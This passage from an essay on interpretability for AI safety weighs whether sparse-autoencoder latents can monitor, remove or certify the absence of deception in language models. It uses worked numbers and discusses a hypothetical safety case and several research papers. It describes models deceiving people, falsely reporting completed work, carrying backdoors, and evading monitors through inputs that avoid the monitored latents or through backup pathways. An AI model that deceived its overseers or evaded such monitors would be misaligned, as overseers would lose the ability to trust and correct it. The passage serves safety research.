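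The conclusion also covers only the text on which somebody recorded the latents. If they were inactive throughout a set of tests, the model deceived nobody in those tests. To extend the conclusion to later use, a developer would have to keep monitoring the latents or show that no future input could activate them.

### How small failures add up

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model commits 1,000 deceptive acts and each involves a single feature. Each premise is true for most of the acts that remain after the step before it:

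| Step | Share that passes | Acts remaining |
|---|---|---|
| A deception feature is present at the inspected layer | 95% | 950 |
| The dictionary has a latent for it | 80% | 760 |
| The latent is on the list | 80% | 608 |
| The latent fires | 90% | 547 |

No single step looks bad, but the listed latents miss 453 of the 1,000 acts. Even if the list included every relevant latent, 316 acts would still go unnoticed because they would activate none of them.

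Inactive latents are therefore weak evidence that a conversation is honest. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is deceptive, and the latents stay inactive in 90% of honest conversations. When they are inactive, the chance that the conversation is deceptive falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,000.

Multiplying the shares is valid here because each one describes only the acts that passed the previous step. An investigator who measured the four shares separately, on different examples, could not simply multiply them, because the failures tend to occur together. A rare kind of deception is less likely to have a latent, and a search is less likely to find any latent it does have. The average can hide these failures. If a tenth of the acts were of a rare kind that never set off a latent, the list could still reach the total of 547 by catching 61% of the others.

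This matters most when a model deceives people repeatedly. If ten acts each had an independent 45% chance of escaping notice, the chance that all ten escaped would be about 1 in 2,900. But if all ten were of the rare kind, they would certainly all escape.

### Detecting deception

A monitor can work even if most of the premises are false. One latent that fired during every deceptive act would be enough, even if the dictionary lacked a hundred other latents for deception.

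In 2024, Anthropic published a sketch of a safety case based on this idea, which Roger Grosse wrote as his own view, not company policy. All the evidence in it is hypothetical. The imagined developers train dictionaries on every layer and identify latents of high concern, such as one for intent to carry out a harmful plan. If any of these fires while the model is in use, the session ends. If they fire more than a handful of times, the developers withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one. To check the monitor, they study three models that researchers deliberately made malign. In every instance of harmful behaviour, some of the latents of concern fire, though the sketch doesn't require all of them to. None fire in situations the developers believe to be benign.

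Goldowsky-Dill, in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, asked how the developers would find latents of high concern. These latents must almost never fire in ordinary use, or the monitor would keep shutting the model down. But dictionaries generally learn only features that occur in their training text, and labelling a latent requires examples on which it fires. He suggested starting with milder cases. For example, a deception latent found when the model plays a shady car salesman might also fire when it falsely assures someone that sabotaged code is safe, though developers would have to test this.

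In reply, the sketch's proponents acknowledged that this was an open problem and suggested that a combination of latents might work better than any single one. For example, an alarm could go off only when the latent for a harmful plan is active and the latents for attributing thoughts to a fictional character are not. This would avoid false alarms when the model writes about a villain, but it would miss deception if the model treated a real situation as fiction.

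### When several latents respond to one act

A defender of incomplete lists can reply that a real lie would rarely depend on a single feature. A false promise to a customer might activate latents for false statements, reassurance and concealment, so a monitor that lacked one of these latents could still catch the lie.

Suppose there are five relevant latents, and each fires independently on 40% of deceptive acts. At least one of them fires on 92% of the acts. If the investigator finds only three of the five, at least one of those three still fires on 78%. This redundancy makes detection much less sensitive to gaps in the list.

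However, the benefit depends on the latents failing on different acts. If all five fired on the same 40%, the last four would add nothing. In the game with the hidden Fascist Leader, DeLeeuw and colleagues had several latents labeled as related to deception, and most of them did not fire during the same lies.

More latents also mean more false alarms. If each of the five fires independently on 1% of honest conversations, at least one fires on about 5% of them. With one deceptive conversation in 1,000, only about 1 alarm in 54 would be genuine. Reviewers might accept that many false alarms if each alarm led to a second, more careful check, but it would be far too many for a monitor that ended the conversation every time.

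Redundancy also does not protect against someone trying to avoid the latents. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that if the latents used for monitoring become public, attackers may construct inputs that do not activate them. They also think sufficiently capable models may learn to represent information in ways that resist analysis. The developers in Anthropic's sketch try to prevent this by never using the latents in training, so that training does not reward the model for suppressing them.

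### Removing deception

Redundant latents make a behaviour harder to remove. Suppose two groups of latents can each produce the same lie, and both are active when the model tells it. Monitoring either group will catch the lie, but turning off one leaves the other to produce it. The second group might instead become active only after the first is turned off, in which case monitoring the unaltered model would never reveal it. Barez and colleagues give a similar example, in which the circuit for deceptive behaviour is reported to be gone, but a backup pathway has emerged after the removal.

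Turning off deception latents can work even if the list is incomplete, because turning off one latent that a lie depends on is enough to stop that lie. But the list must include at least one necessary latent for every way the model can deceive, including ways that the investigator's tests never triggered. A latent that fires reliably during lies without helping to cause them, such as one for guilt, would help detect lies, but turning it off wouldn't prevent them.

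In Anthropic's sketch, the developers find that turning off their latents of concern prevents the harmful behaviour in all three malign models. This would be good evidence that the latents help to cause it in those models, but a naturally misaligned model might produce harmful behaviour in other ways. Barez and colleagues also point out that an erased ability may remain accessible through certain prompts, with nothing to alert the developers.

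### Certifying that deception is absent

Certification is the most demanding use because it has to cover kinds of deception that nobody has seen the model use. Any model trained on human writing will represent lying in some way, so a developer could certify only that the model does not use its deception features to mislead people. That certification requires all four premises, plus a reason to expect the result to hold on new inputs.

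The developers in Anthropic's sketch address missing latents with an argument about training data. They estimate how many training examples it takes to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only appears in a particular context, and how many repetitions an SAE needs to learn a feature. Suppose a backdoor takes at least 500 examples and an SAE needs 100 repetitions. A random fifth of the model's pretraining text would contain about 100 of the backdoor examples, so the developers would train the SAE on somewhat more than a fifth. The sketch assumes that a deliberately designed backdoor takes fewer examples than misalignment that arises naturally. If so, an SAE trained on enough text to learn features for the backdoor should also learn features for natural misalignment.

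This is one of the few proposals for ruling out missing latents without already knowing what they represent. It assumes that the dictionary is wide enough to hold features that rare, which the frequency rule suggests would take a lot of compute. It also assumes that misalignment comes from pretraining text and creates a rare feature, but misalignment may come from later training instead, and it may combine common features. According to the sketch's own list of limitations, missing features are hard to deal with, and the experiments might need an impractical number of examples or latents.

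### How complete the evidence has to be

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) say enumerative safety would require researchers to decompose the model into all its features, interpret each one accurately, and be confident they had missed nothing. They call the idea exciting but "likely unachievable with current techniques". They rate dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, as giving low confidence. They consider it vital to fix or bound the effects of reconstruction error and incomplete labels before drawing high-confidence conclusions.

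Shah and colleagues thought interpretability was very far from giving the confidence needed for an alignment test that forms a major part of a safety case. They don't think this makes interpretability useless, because other uses need less confidence. Low-confidence methods are enough for red teaming (searching for inputs that make a model misbehave), for finding out why a model failed, and for a monitor that uses little compute and passes suspicious cases on to a better one. A very reliable monitor, however, needs high confidence.

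They also give a reason why a complete dictionary might be possible in principle. Every sophisticated concept in a model must have been useful on some of its training data, or the model would not have learned it. If activations really are sparse sums of directions, a dictionary trained on all of that data could therefore find every concept. But a dictionary of limited width may still leave out a concept even though the data contains examples of it.

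In their position paper, Peng and colleagues propose that safety teams use SAEs for discovery instead, for example to find a model's undesirable behaviours. An unreliable latent does less harm in discovery because, once it has suggested a concept, researchers can label data for that concept directly and no longer need the latent. If the latent missed half the cases, researchers can see that from the new labels. A monitor that relied on the same latent would miss those cases too.

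For example, an SAE might reveal that a model exaggerates how thoroughly it has tested its code. The safety team could then collect examples of this, train a probe and measure how often the model does it. The list would be useful even if it contained only a tenth of the model's deception features, but the team couldn't tell from it how many other kinds of deception remained. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs may yet improve at acting on known concepts, which some people consider more important than discovering new ones.

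Barez and colleagues are most concerned about false confidence. In one of their hypothetical cases, a team reports that it "found no deception circuit" after examining 30% of a model's computations, but the circuit is in the other 70%. In another, a team examines the 1,000 latents that seem most relevant to malicious properties. It finds none that contribute to deceptive behaviour and concludes that the model has become safer, but latents with harmless descriptions are responsible for that behaviour. They also point out that an SAE is a simplified stand-in for part of the model, so the model may have a mechanism that the SAE lacks.

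But they do not think developers should generally wait for a complete understanding. They suggest that partial understanding together with strong behavioural safeguards may already be enough for ordinary AI services, except in high-stakes areas.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who also worked on Shah and colleagues' paper, takes a similar view in a personal post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He no longer believes that interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He responds to the claim that a model has no deception circuits by asking, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" He also doubts that behavioural tests can provide high reliability, and recommends combining imperfect methods that are likely to fail in different ways.

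One commenter on Nanda's post proposed getting around the problem by running only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the 0.1% where a deception circuit might be. One reply was that existing explanations account for at most about 20% to 50% of even the small parts of a model they try to explain. Another was that an SAE's reconstruction could carry over things nobody had understood, for example in the exact strengths of the latents, so replacing the original activations with the reconstruction might not remove them.

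The benefit of combining methods depends on how much their failures overlap. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive acts and the latents miss 45%. If the failures are independent, both methods miss only 9% of acts. If the latents catch only acts that the tests also catch, 20% still go undetected, and the list adds nothing. The two methods might fail on different acts, because a model may be able to control what it writes more easily than how it represents things internally. But the same people often design the tests and choose the examples used to find the latents, so both methods could miss a kind of deception that those people never thought of.

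### Wording a claim of absence

Barez and colleagues recommend that every report state how much the researchers examined and which tools they used. For example, a team that looked only at the components and connections in the top 10% by attribution score (an estimate of their effect on the output) should say so, instead of claiming that the model has no deception circuit. This is more honest, but it only describes where the team looked. The top 10% might contain nearly all the latents involved in deception or very few of them, so a reader also needs to know how many known cases of deception the method catches.

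The claim should also name the exact version of the model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that developers work to improve abilities that could undermine a safety case. For instance, situational awareness makes a model a better agent, and understanding what people believe makes it better at both conversation and deception. The review concludes that a safety case must justify when it expires.

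*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that safety arguments also identify their simplifications and explain why each is true enough for the decision at hand. Treating deception as a fixed set of features at one layer is one such simplification. It might be acceptable for a monitor tested on many examples, but not for certifying that deception is absent. The paper also proposes that the person making the decision record what they do not understand and whether it matters. The method is provisional, and the researchers have tried it on only two scenarios so far.

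Consider the claim "We searched the model's features and found no sign of deception." With invented details, a more careful version might read:

> We studied the 3 March version of Model A, using activations after layer 20 of 40. Our TopK dictionary has 131,072 latents, and we trained it on web text and the model's own transcripts. We found 38 latents relevant to deception by searching labels and comparing deceptive with honest transcripts. On new transcripts, at least one of these fired in 270 of 300 role-played lies, in 42 of 100 false reports about completed work, and in 5% of honest transcripts. We then gave the model 2,000 coding tasks. At least one of the 38 latents fired in 96 of them, and reviewers who read those transcripts found no deception. We did not examine other layers or test other kinds of deception. This result no longer applies if the model is trained further.

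Overall, the latents caught 312 of the 400 deceptive transcripts, or 78%. They caught only 42% of the false reports about completed work, which is probably the relevant figure for coding tasks.

Finding no deception in 2,000 tasks gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.15% of such tasks involve deception that the latents would catch. If the latents catch 42% of deception, the upper limit for all deception is about 0.36%. The overall figure of 78% would give a limit of 0.19%, making the model look almost twice as safe.

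Even the higher limit assumes that the reviewers recognise deception when they read it, and that the latents detect it as well on the coding tasks as they did on the test transcripts. If the model can deceive people in a way that none of the 38 latents respond to, the 2,000 tasks set no limit on how often it does so.
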